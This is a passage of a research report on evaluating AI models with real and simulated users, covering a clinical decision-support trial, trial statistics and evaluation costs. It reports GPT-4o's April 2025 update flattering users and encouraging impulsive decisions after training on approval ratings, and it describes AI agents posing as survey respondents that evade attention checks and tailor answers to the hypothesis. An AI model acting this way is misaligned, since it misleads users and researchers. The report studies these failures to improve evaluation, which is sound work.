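| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% | 4% |

The error rates are estimates for the main period, based on the relative and absolute reductions that Korom and colleagues report. The reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors in the first month were not statistically significant.

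### What made clinicians use it

In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, AI Consult's most serious warning. Penda could compare the groups because it also ran the tool for the control group, without showing those clinicians the results. Clinicians with the tool were apparently missing many of the red alerts or choosing not to act on them.

Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found a problem that testing before launch had missed. AI Consult slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so its advice arrived late. Penda rewrote the software so that responses took less than three seconds on average. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when it was too late to change the prescription. Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit.

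In March, Penda began a more active effort to get clinicians to respond to the alerts. It chose experienced users in each clinic to help their colleagues, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the control group.

It's hard to say how much the coaching contributed, because Penda had also changed the software and the alert thresholds, and clinicians had gained more practice. AI Consult may not have become more effective at all. For treatment errors, the published confidence intervals imply a P-value of roughly 0.07 for the difference between the first month and the main period. The reduction in errors in choosing tests was slightly smaller in the main period than in the first month.

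The comparison between clinicians with and without AI Consult is more convincing, because Penda assigned them at random. But the doctors who rated the visits saw only the written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect better notes rather than better care. OpenAI also funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the raters, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

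### Longer visits and two deaths

Better decisions did not lead to a clear improvement in patients' health. In follow-up calls eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Chance could easily explain a difference this small, and only about 39% of patients answered the calls.

The trial also found that visits took longer with AI Consult, which a test of the model alone would have missed. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. If the average difference is similar, 1,000 visits a day would require about 57 extra hours of clinicians' time daily. A clinic with a long queue might decide that the benefit wasn't worth the delay, or hire more staff.

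Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the trial, and reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm. Two of the reports concerned patients who died, and AI Consult had produced red alerts for both. One patient's clinician was in the control group and couldn't see the alerts. The other patient, an infant, had a clinician with access to the tool, but early in the trial alerts didn't always appear, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Both cases would probably have counted as successes in a test of the model alone.

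Penda was unusually well prepared to introduce such a tool, because it already had electronic records and years of experience with simpler decision aids. A clinic that installed the same software without watching how staff used it might get results closer to Penda's in the first month.

One finding suggests that patients' satisfaction may be an unreliable measure of the quality of care. Of the patients who had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. But if patients like leaving with a prescription, a clinic that measures quality by how many go elsewhere could reward bad prescribing.

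### The update that users liked

OpenAI faced a similar problem with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company tested updates at the time. OpenAI ran automated tests of skills, behaviour and safety, and experienced staff talked with the model in what they called "vibe checks". It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

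The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly report flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well.

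OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong with the model. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI believes several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks these changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

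### How approval can hide a harm

Suppose 2% of conversations involve someone who wants support for a bad decision, such as stopping a medicine without asking a doctor. The old version of the model challenges these users, and 50% of them approve of its replies. The new version praises their courage, and 90% approve. Both versions get 80% approval in all other conversations.

| Conversations | Share of the total | Approval, old version | Approval, new version |
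| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User wants support for a bad decision | 2% | 50% | 90% |
| All others | 98% | 80% | 80% |
| All conversations | 100% | 79.4% | 80.2% |

The new version wins the A/B test entirely because of the conversations in which it does harm, so a larger test would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

Like an uplift trial, an A/B test assigns people at random, so it can reliably show that a new version increased approval. But random assignment doesn't make approval a good measure of whether the advice helped. The user rates a response within seconds, while the harm may come weeks later or affect someone else, such as a partner the user has just decided to leave. OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Similarly, in the experiments with flattering models, people preferred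 the responses that made them less willing to apologise.

The A/B test was also a poor check on the training because both used the same kind of feedback. If thumbs-up ratings reward flattery, training on them can make a model more flattering, and a test that counts them will then show an improvement. A company could get a more independent check by asking reviewers to read a sample of conversations about important decisions, without telling them which version wrote the replies. It could also ask users a few weeks later whether they still think the advice was good.

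Programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the expert testers' judgment. With hindsight, this is hard to dispute. But testers may also feel uneasy about versions that turn out to be harmless, and it would be useful to know how often this happens. A vague concern is perhaps most useful as a reason to run a more specific test before launch.

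OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch. Volunteers might describe problems that a thumbs-up button can't record, though they may be unusually confident with chatbots.

### Staged releases as natural experiments

OpenAI gave the update to all ChatGPT users in about a day. A slower release would have exposed fewer people before the company noticed the problem. But a small group of users had already tried the update in the A/B test, so more stages would help only if OpenAI also looked for the right problems at each one.

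A staged release can also help researchers measure a model's effect, because some people get access before others. In a natural experiment, a difference like this, which arises for practical reasons, replaces random assignment. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called phased rollouts an underused opportunity. Companies often can't give a product to everyone at once anyway, so working with researchers would add little to the cost. The study would also include the product's actual users, whom researchers may otherwise struggle to recruit.

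Suppose a hospital group installs an assistant in its northern clinics in March and its southern clinics in June, because it has only one team of technicians. Between February and April, the error rate falls from 30% to 22% in the north and from 34% to 31% in the south. The north improved by 8 points, but the south improved by 3 points without the assistant, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 5 points.

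This estimate assumes that the northern clinics would also have improved by 3 points without the assistant. That is plausible if the order depended only on where the technicians lived. It's less plausible if the north went first because its managers were keen to reduce errors, since they may have made other changes at the same time. Researchers can check whether the two regions followed similar trends in earlier months, but a flu outbreak in one region could still distort the result. Forty clinics that started at different times would provide more reliable evidence than two regions.

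The assistant must also have no effect on clinics still waiting for it. At Penda, one clinician said that better notes from AI users had a "ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool. If those notes also improved the colleagues' decisions, the trial would have underestimated the benefit. The model and the way clinics record errors need to stay the same too. For example, if AI Consult prompted clinicians to record more of their mistakes, a natural experiment that counted recorded mistakes could make the tool look harmful.

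A company can avoid some of these problems by drawing lots to decide who gets access first. The rollout then becomes a randomised trial, as it did at Penda. This has few drawbacks when everyone will eventually get the product, though a company may not want to make its most important customers wait.

Allocating access by lottery is much less suitable when a developer limits access for safety, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Selected partners can report unexpected failures and show how skilled security teams use a model. But they may already have been better at finding security flaws than organisations without access, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the model's effect. A low rate of misuse among the partners would also be weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could use the model.

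## Why is it hard to study responses across many unvetted users?

An unvetted user is a person whose identity, skill, intentions and vulnerability nobody has checked. Nearly everyone who uses a public chatbot is unvetted, and some harms are so rare that only a very large study of such users could detect them. But a developer that gives an unreleased model to thousands of strangers may lose control of the model or hurt someone, and some of the strangers may be AI agents. Simulated users avoid these risks, but their answers vary less than real people's, so they are a poor guide to rare harms.

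### How many users does a rare harm require?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. This gives an idea of how rare a serious problem can be, though it isn't a rate of harm, because many of these people would have had symptoms without ChatGPT. Suppose a new model does harm 0.07% of its users, or seven in every 10,000.

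If researchers give the model to n people, the chance that it harms none of them is (1 − 0.0007)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this has to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0007) = −2.9957 / −0.00070025 ≈ 4,280

Few studies are that large. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median size of 110 people, and a study of that size would have about a 7% chance of including a case. The four-week ChatGPT trial, with 981 people, would have about an even chance.

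Even if none of 4,280 people came to harm, the true rate of harm could be close to 0.07%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, 0.07% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people.

If researchers did see a case, they would still need a comparison group to find out whether the model had caused it. Suppose 0.07% of people have a crisis while using the old model and 0.10% while using the new one. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the sample-size formula for uplift studies gives:

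n = 7.84 × [0.0007 × 0.9993 + 0.0010 × 0.9990] / 0.0003² ≈ 148,000 per arm

With that many people, researchers would expect about 104 crises in one arm and 148 in the other. To detect a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14%, they would need about 33,600 people per arm.

These figures assume that researchers identify every case correctly. OpenAI compares the difficulty it faces to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose software catches 90% of real crises and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. In the arm with 104 crises, it would catch about 94 and raise about 148 false alarms. Researchers who relied on these flags would need about 380,000 people per arm instead of 148,000.

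OpenAI partly avoids the problem by testing models on difficult conversations before release. In more than 1,000 conversations related to mental health, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 92% of the time, according to OpenAI's automated scoring, compared with 27% for the previous version. A test like this can show a large improvement quickly because every conversation is a hard case. But OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

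Researchers can also measure a warning sign that is more common than the serious harm. For example, they would need about 2,200 people per arm to detect a rise from 5% to 7% in the share of people who sleep badly after late-night chats. They would then have to show that the warning sign predicts the serious harm, which may take another large study.

### Participants who leak or misuse the model

A participant could photograph an unreleased model's answers, post them online or save thousands of them to train a rival system. Anonymous volunteers have little to lose by doing this, unlike employees, who might lose their jobs. If one participant in 1,000 would leak something, the chance of a leak is about 10% in a study of 100 people and 99% in a study of 5,000.

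For most user-response studies, a leak would mainly be a commercial problem. Researchers studying mood or medical decisions can use the version with normal safeguards, the same one the public would get. Misuse studies are riskier because they often need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Someone who learns a dangerous procedure during the study will still know it afterwards, even if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can't knowingly recruit real attackers, but a large open call could let one in. OpenAI's 2024 trial gave its unrestricted model only to biologists, in a supervised room, which would be hard to do with thousands of people.

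### The people most at risk

Researchers can protect vulnerable people by excluding them, but they may then miss the harm they want to measure. Suppose 1% of users have a history of psychosis, and a new model harms 7% of them and nobody else. The overall rate of harm is 0.07%. If researchers exclude everyone with such a history, they will find no harm however many people they recruit.

Recruiting only people with a history of psychosis would shrink the study from 148,000 people per arm to about 1,350, which is enough to tell a crisis rate of 7% from one of 10%. But researchers would be giving 1,350 people a model they suspect is dangerous for them, and if they were right, about 40 more would have a crisis than with the old model. It's hard to imagine an ethics committee approving this.

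Ibrahim and colleagues note that people have linked long-term use of AI companions to serious harm among vulnerable users, and that some cases have led to lawsuits. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on harm from chatbots.

Kempermann and colleagues' study of health and financial advice suggests that a sample of low-risk volunteers could be misleading. When their AI judge was given the user's circumstances, it rated the advice as less safe for highly vulnerable people, but not for people with low vulnerability. If that pattern holds, a study of healthy people with secure incomes would make the advice look at least as safe as a test that ignored users' circumstances would, and it would miss the people for whom the advice was unsafe.

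Screening also depends on what people know and are willing to say about themselves. Some don't have a diagnosis yet, and others may hide one because they want the payment. Screening can also miss later changes, since a person who was well at the start of a four-week trial may lose their job in the second week.

### Consent and the duty to intervene

Participants need to understand the risks to give informed consent, but nobody fully knows the risks of a new model. Explaining the study honestly can also affect its results. Someone who reads that a study is about emotional dependence may watch for signs of it and use the chatbot less.

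Ibrahim and colleagues recommend borrowing practices from fields that have more experience with such studies, including training participants, debriefing them carefully and asking for their feedback. These practices are manageable with 50 people, but with 300,000 the debriefing would probably be a web page, which people who had dropped out might never see. Ethics review also becomes harder, because the committee may approve a study of one version of the model and then learn that the developer has replaced it.

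Researchers also need to decide what to do if a participant appears to be in danger. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In a trial with two arms of 148,000 people each, that would be about 444 people in a week. If a clinician needed an hour to check on each of them, the trial would need 11 full-time clinicians, without counting false alarms. The researchers would also have to know who the participants were and how to reach them, so they couldn't promise anonymity.

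If trial staff contact every participant who seems to be in crisis, participants may do better than ordinary users of the same model, in which case the trial will underestimate the harm. Researchers could instead count the first clear warning sign as the outcome, then end that person's participation and offer help. They would learn how often the model leads people towards a crisis, but not how often people would have recovered without help.

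### False identities and AI-written answers

Researchers often recruit large samples through online panels, whose members take surveys for money. Some members lie about who they are. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* (2025) warns that one fraudster can use software to pose as many respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* points out that people also have an incentive to join studies they don't qualify for.

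False claims are a particular problem for studies of small groups. Suppose 2% of a panel's members have had psychosis, and 3% of the others falsely claim that they have. About 60% of the people who claim to qualify for a study of psychosis would then never have had it.

Language models can now produce convincing false respondents. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. It answers as an invented person with a set age, education and income, remembers its earlier answers, and types one letter at a time with occasional mistakes. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It could also work out the researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported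 it. The paper shows that such fraud is possible but does not measure how common it is.

Later studies tried to measure how often AI agents answer online surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave a survey to AI agents, to 211 people in person and to people on seven online platforms. Five of their 12 detection tests reliably distinguished people from ordinary AI agents. One checked typing patterns, and another hid an instruction in transparent text that only software would read.

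Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. The online failure rate ranged from 6% on the research platform Prolific to 41% among people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could easily be due to chance.

The suspicious responses also changed the survey's results. On a question about how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the MTurk group's average rating was 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. Once the researchers removed the suspicious responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

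One agent, whose designer knew exactly how the tests worked, evaded them every time. But it took 22.5 minutes to complete the survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid only $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore think such agents are unlikely to be common. This argument is weaker for studies of chatbots, because a four-week trial has to pay participants much more than $1, and agents will probably become cheaper to run.

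A preprint funded by Prolific found less evidence of AI. According to Retraction Watch, its detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Andrew Gordon, the lead author and a Prolific employee, thinks most of the flagged responses came from older, simpler bots because the responses were so poor. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine its tool. The objection is reasonable, but Zhang and colleagues, who published their materials, also found a low rate on Prolific and a high one on MTurk.

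Real people who get AI to write their answers may be a larger problem. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some no doubt had harmless reasons, but one answer read "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". In another study they cite, up to 24% of participants used language models after researchers had asked them not to.

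Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood confuses people who get help from AI with agents that work alone. They add that an agent would need a believable account history to stay on a well-run panel, which Westwood didn't test. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their distinction is still useful because the two problems need different solutions. But *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) warns that most research platforms ask for little proof that a participant is human, so researchers can't assume every panel is well run.

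Fraud distorts some results much more than others, and rare harms are especially easy to misjudge. If 10% of participants in both arms of a persuasion study are agents with no opinions to change, a true effect of 10 points will look like 9. But if 1% of participants are fake and 5% of those claim that the chatbot caused a breakdown, the reported rate would rise from 0.07% to about 0.12%. Random assignment would spread the false reports across both arms but wouldn't remove them.

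Researchers can make cheating harder by blocking pasted text, presenting instructions as videos or collecting answers in live video calls. Rilla and colleagues consider live calls the most reliable. But these calls take a lot of staff time, and people may be less willing to discuss loneliness or self-harm on camera. Repeated warnings about AI can also make participants suspect that they're talking to a machine, which could spoil a comparison of human and AI persuaders.

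### What the workarounds give up

| Workaround | Main benefit | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vetted pool, whose members' identity and background researchers have checked | Less fraud and fewer dangerous participants | People who would refuse or fail the checks |
| Supervised devices | Fewer leaks and less secret use of other AI | Private use, such as at home late at night |
| Proxy tasks | Participants learn nothing dangerous | Certainty that the result applies to the real task |
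| Small paid panel | Staff can watch over everyone | Rare harms, and people's own reasons for using a chatbot |
| Opt-in preview | Real users with their own problems | Secrecy, and people who don't volunteer |
| Anonymous model comparison site | Many conversations without naming the model | Knowledge of who the users are and what happens to them |
| Privacy-preserving analysis of use after release | Enough users to find rare problems | The chance to prevent harm before release |

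The first four mostly suit misuse studies, where researchers need close control and only a limited number of participants. They work less well for studying dependence or distress, because someone who talks to a chatbot alone at night may behave very differently on a supervised laptop.

In an **opt-in preview**, existing users choose to try a model before its general release. If 20,000 people volunteer, the developer can randomly assign half of them to the new model and keep the rest on the old one. Because both groups volunteered, differences between volunteers and other users don't bias the comparison, though the result may still not apply to people who would never volunteer. With 10,000 people per group, the trial could detect an increase in a rare harm only if the new model roughly tripled its rate, from 0.07% to about 0.22%. But it could measure more common effects, such as worse sleep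 or less contact with friends. For a model with its safeguards on, an opt-in preview seems the best compromise, provided that the developer offers help to people in trouble and can withdraw the model quickly.

**Anonymous comparison sites** show visitors replies from two unnamed models and ask which they prefer. A developer can enter an unreleased model under a code name and collect many votes quickly. But votes measure approval, and approval also rose when OpenAI's model became more flattering. Many visitors come out of curiosity and leave after a few messages, so developers can't learn from the site how the model affects someone who relies on it. Ibrahim and colleagues raise a related concern about crowdsourcing sites that turn safety testing into a game, for example by challenging people to break a model within a minute.

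OpenAI produced its 0.07% estimate by analysing use after release. To protect privacy, a developer can have software summarise conversations, remove identifying details and show staff only patterns that many users share. But a rule that hides small groups could also hide the rarest harms. The records also end when a user closes the app, so they can't show whether someone later recovered or went to hospital. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a partial solution, in which researchers combined analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the people who had them.

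Outside researchers rarely have data on responses across many unvetted users. Public collections of conversations mostly come from people who chose to share them, and may not represent ordinary users. Kempermann and colleagues point to EU rules that let approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines. Those rules would cover ChatGPT if the EU classed it as either.

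Analysis after release comes too late to protect a model's first users, but it can help the developer test the next model. Records from the old model show which dangerous situations occur and how people describe them, so evaluators can write more realistic tests.

### How simulated users work

A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person in a conversation with the model under test. Researchers might give it the profile of a 58-year-old man who lives alone, has stopped taking his medicine and doesn't want to talk about it. They also give it a goal, such as getting advice about poor sleep, and rules for when to mention the medicine. The two models then take turns for perhaps 30 messages, and a person or a third model scores the conversation.

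Researchers can run thousands of these conversations overnight without putting anybody at risk. They can also change a single detail, such as the man's age, to see whether the model treats him differently.

Profiles range from a few demographic facts to material from long interviews with real people. *Simulating Public Opinion* (2025) argues that facts such as age and income are often not enough to predict someone's opinions, and adds moral and political attitudes. More detail doesn't always help. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight added voter records, information about attitudes and a better model to its simulated respondents, but predictions of President Trump's approval rating became less accurate and predictions about immigration remained poor. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

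A simulated user can write that it feels lonely, but researchers can't measure its loneliness as they would a person's. If they instruct it to become attached to the chatbot, they learn nothing from its attachment about how people would feel. Simulated users are therefore better suited to testing how the chatbot behaves in a long conversation, for example whether after 20 messages it starts to encourage a delusion that it would have questioned after one.

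### Do simulated users behave like real people?

The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, who collected 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical participants and each experiment's messages. GPT-4 predicted many of the outcomes surprisingly well, according to an article on the paper by QUT, an Australian university. A developer might therefore use a model to choose the two or three most worrying of 20 chatbot versions, then test those on people.

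Predicting an experiment's average result is easier than reproducing how much people differ. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that simulated respondents' answers can vary less than real people's. It concludes that simulated respondents can't replace human samples for estimating how common a condition is, how groups differ or who is at clinical risk.

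Suppose real users' scores on a distress questionnaire follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a score at least 20 points above the average indicates a serious problem. About 2.3% of people would score that high. If simulated users had the same average but a standard deviation of 7 points, only about 0.2% would. The simulation would miss about nine in ten serious cases even though its average was correct.

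These comparisons mostly concern survey answers. Bean and colleagues' medical study is more relevant to chatbots because real and simulated patients both had conversations with the same models. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, so a developer that relied on simulated patients would have overestimated how safely the public could use the models.

Other simulations may work better, and a developer can check its own on models it has already tested with people. If it has human results for five earlier models, it can test whether simulated users rank them in the same order. A random ranking would match the human order one time in 120. With three models, it would match one time in six, so a match would be much weaker evidence.

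The developer should also check whether simulated users leave out as much information, change the subject as often and give up as early as real users do. It would need to repeat these checks when it changes the model that plays the user, since a new model is like a new group of participants.

Simulated users are hardest to check for the groups where researchers need them most. Researchers may want to simulate users with psychosis because they can't ethically expose real patients to a risky model, but that leaves no trial results to compare the simulation with. Conversations that patients donate after using a public chatbot could show whether simulated patients write like real ones, but would be less useful for checking how people respond to a new model.

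## What does each method cost?

Running an existing test on a new model can cost from less than a dollar to around $10,000, while the largest laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million. The gap is much smaller if you include the cost of creating the test, since some biology benchmarks cost about as much to create as a trial costs to run. These benchmarks can also become much less useful within months. Hardly anyone seems to have published the full cost of an online experiment or a workplace trial.

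| Method | Money | Calendar time | Staff | What can be reused | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability test with written questions | $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build two biology benchmarks; far less to rerun | Days to rerun | Experts to write and check questions | The whole test, until models outgrow it | Leaked questions |
| Capability test with agent tasks | About $800 for a typical agent on a set of benchmarks; about $9,500 for one demanding benchmark | Hours to days to rerun | Engineers, and experts for the human comparison | The whole test, until models outgrow it | Agents reach real outside systems |
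| Uplift study in a laboratory | $1.9 million | Eight weeks, plus long preparation | Four people for over a year | Tasks, procedures and trained staff | Accidents; participants learn dangerous skills |
| Online study of decisions or opinions | £2.25 per participant in one study; no published total | Weeks to months | Researchers and subject experts | Scenarios and software | Participants believe something false |
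| Four-week study of mood and dependence | No published total | A month, plus preparation | Researchers, and clinicians for people in distress | Questionnaires and software | Distress or unhealthy attachment |
| Operational trial | No published total | 11 weeks at Penda's clinics | Support staff and independent reviewers | Lessons for similar workplaces | Harm to patients or customers |

### A trial can cost less than a benchmark

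The $1.9 million figure, about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants, comes from Luca Righetti's METR post about Active Site's trial. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. All three totals fall within the $0.2 million to $5 million that Open Philanthropy expected to give each evaluation project it funded in 2025.

Participants in the trial attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Their attendance totaled about 22,600 hours, so each hour cost roughly $84. Besides paying them, Active Site had to provide a laboratory, materials, safety officers and DNA sequencing that returned results within a day. Hong and colleagues report that the two arms worked in separate spaces, in morning and afternoon shifts. The researchers balanced the arms within each shift so that everyone had enough room.

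Sharing equipment saves money but can weaken the evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that one person's mistake with a shared machine can affect someone else's result. If one participant contaminates an incubator and ten people's cells die, the ten failures count as only one independent piece of evidence.

Recruiting fewer people also saves money, but it makes differences between groups harder to detect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists an Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants. If eight people were split equally and three of the four with AI succeeded but none of the controls did, the difference would not be statistically significant (two-sided P = 0.14).

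The average of $12,400 per participant is a poor guide to the price of a larger trial because, according to Righetti, most of the costs are fixed. Suppose $1.1 million was fixed and the other $0.8 million grew with the number of participants, at about $5,200 each. A trial of 300 people, roughly the number needed to detect the improvement in DNA assembly that better advice might bring, would then cost about $2.7 million. Detecting the matching improvement on all three core tasks would take more than 2,000 people and at least $11.6 million, even if one laboratory could hold them all. Choosing a more sensitive outcome could therefore save millions of dollars.

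### How saturation makes a benchmark expensive

A developer can spread the cost of building a test over every release that the test informs:

cost per release = (building cost ÷ number of releases) + running cost

Suppose a benchmark costs $400,000 to build and $500 to run on each release. If the developer uses it for 20 releases, it costs $20,500 per release. If models outscore experts after two releases and the developer can no longer use it to rule out a risk, it costs $200,500 per release.

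Righetti argues that models beat most benchmarks within months. By early 2025, Open Philanthropy counted LAB-Bench as saturated or nearly so, because a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of its five categories. A $2.9 million benchmark that can rule out risks for three years costs just under $1 million a year. If it can do so for only six months, it costs the equivalent of $5.8 million a year, enough to pay for three trials like Active Site's. This calculation overstates the loss for a developer that mainly wants to compare models.

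A trial's results also go out of date, but researchers can repeat the same tasks with newer models, as long as most people still fail them. Researchers could save more by reusing the 2025 control group and recruiting only people who will have AI. This is risky because the new recruits might be more able or experienced. The internet also changes, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that parts of it already looked different in 2025 than in 2023.

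### The price of running agents

Agent tests cost more to run than written questions because an agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per attempt. Their shared software cut testing time from weeks to hours.

Costs vary widely around such averages. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) estimates from the leaderboard's records that testing one agent across most of these benchmarks typically costs about $800 in fees to model providers. A single run of the GAIA benchmark cost as much as $2,829. On a set of programming tasks, the cost per task ranged from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and the software that controlled it.

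The most expensive tests resemble long research projects. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, estimates that it costs about $9,500 to test one agent on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. That figure includes computing and automated grading, but not the salaries of the people running the test.

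Higher spending doesn't always produce a higher score. In one comparison in the article, an agent that cost $1,577 to test completed 40% of its web-browsing tasks, while another that cost $171 to test completed 42%.

Repeating the tests multiplies their cost. Hugging Face estimates that running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Repetition matters especially for dangerous tasks, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If an agent succeeds at a task 5% of the time, evaluators need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At $32 per attempt, testing that one task would cost almost $1,900.

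Evaluators can save money by limiting how much computing power an agent may use, but they may then underestimate what the agent can do. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising these limits changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast AI appears to be improving.

Falling prices make a low spending limit even riskier. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year. A dangerous task that takes $9,000 of computing today might cost between $10 and $1,000 a year from now. An evaluator who spent only $1,000 today would miss an ability that many users could soon afford. Cottier thinks thorough and timely testing may cost millions of dollars a year.

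Ndzomga proposes a cheaper method that keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and still ranks agents in nearly the right order. The method is much less reliable for predicting an agent's score, so it suits a public ranking better than deciding whether a model has passed an expert bar. It also drops the tasks that almost no agent has solved, where a first success could matter most.

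### Are skilled staff scarcer than money?

Righetti thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of talented staff, especially people who can run a complicated operation. Before Active Site's trial began, the team had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 people. Afterwards, someone had to look through hundreds of pages of conversations to find where the models had given bad advice.

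The interviews by Paskov and colleagues partly support him. Ten of their 16 practitioners had worked on only one uplift study, and interviewees asked to suggest other experts often named people already on the researchers' list. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 12 had subject experts on the team and eight had social scientists. It is probably hard to find one person who understands virology, trial statistics and language models, so a team needs several specialists who can work together.

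Still, Righetti helped run the trial he was writing about, and his post encourages readers to apply for jobs at Active Site. Funding also affects staffing, since an organisation with several years of funding can train and keep people. Active Site says that repeating large trials will take sustained commitment and resources.

His claim seems right for the largest AI companies. Hugging Face estimates that training a leading language model costs $50 million to $100 million, so a $1.9 million trial would add about 2% to 4% to that cost. The claim is less convincing for universities and small nonprofits. Hugging Face says a single GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool their contributions or that government institutes could run the trials.

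### What it costs to add a model

Righetti also says that adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and Active Site gave participants two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. But GPT-5 arrived with just over two weeks left, and Opus 4.1 in the final week.

Adding a model during a trial of AI in general takes few extra resources because participants already have computers, bench space and accounts. But a developer can't use the results to isolate its own model's effect, because participants can switch between models and may have finished some of the tasks before the new one was added. To measure that effect, Active Site would have needed another arm. With 77 people and 156 hours each, that would have meant about 12,000 more hours of laboratory work.

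### Online studies and workplaces

Online studies can be cheap per person. Bean and colleagues paid the participants in their medical study £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, not including the doctors' work or the researchers' salaries. At the same rate, paying the 76,977 people in the political persuasion study would have cost about £173,000.

Longer studies of rare harms would cost far more. A study large enough to compare how often two models lead to a crisis could need about 296,000 people. If each received £20 for a month of short daily conversations, payments would total about £5.9 million, excluding the cost of clinicians to help people in distress.

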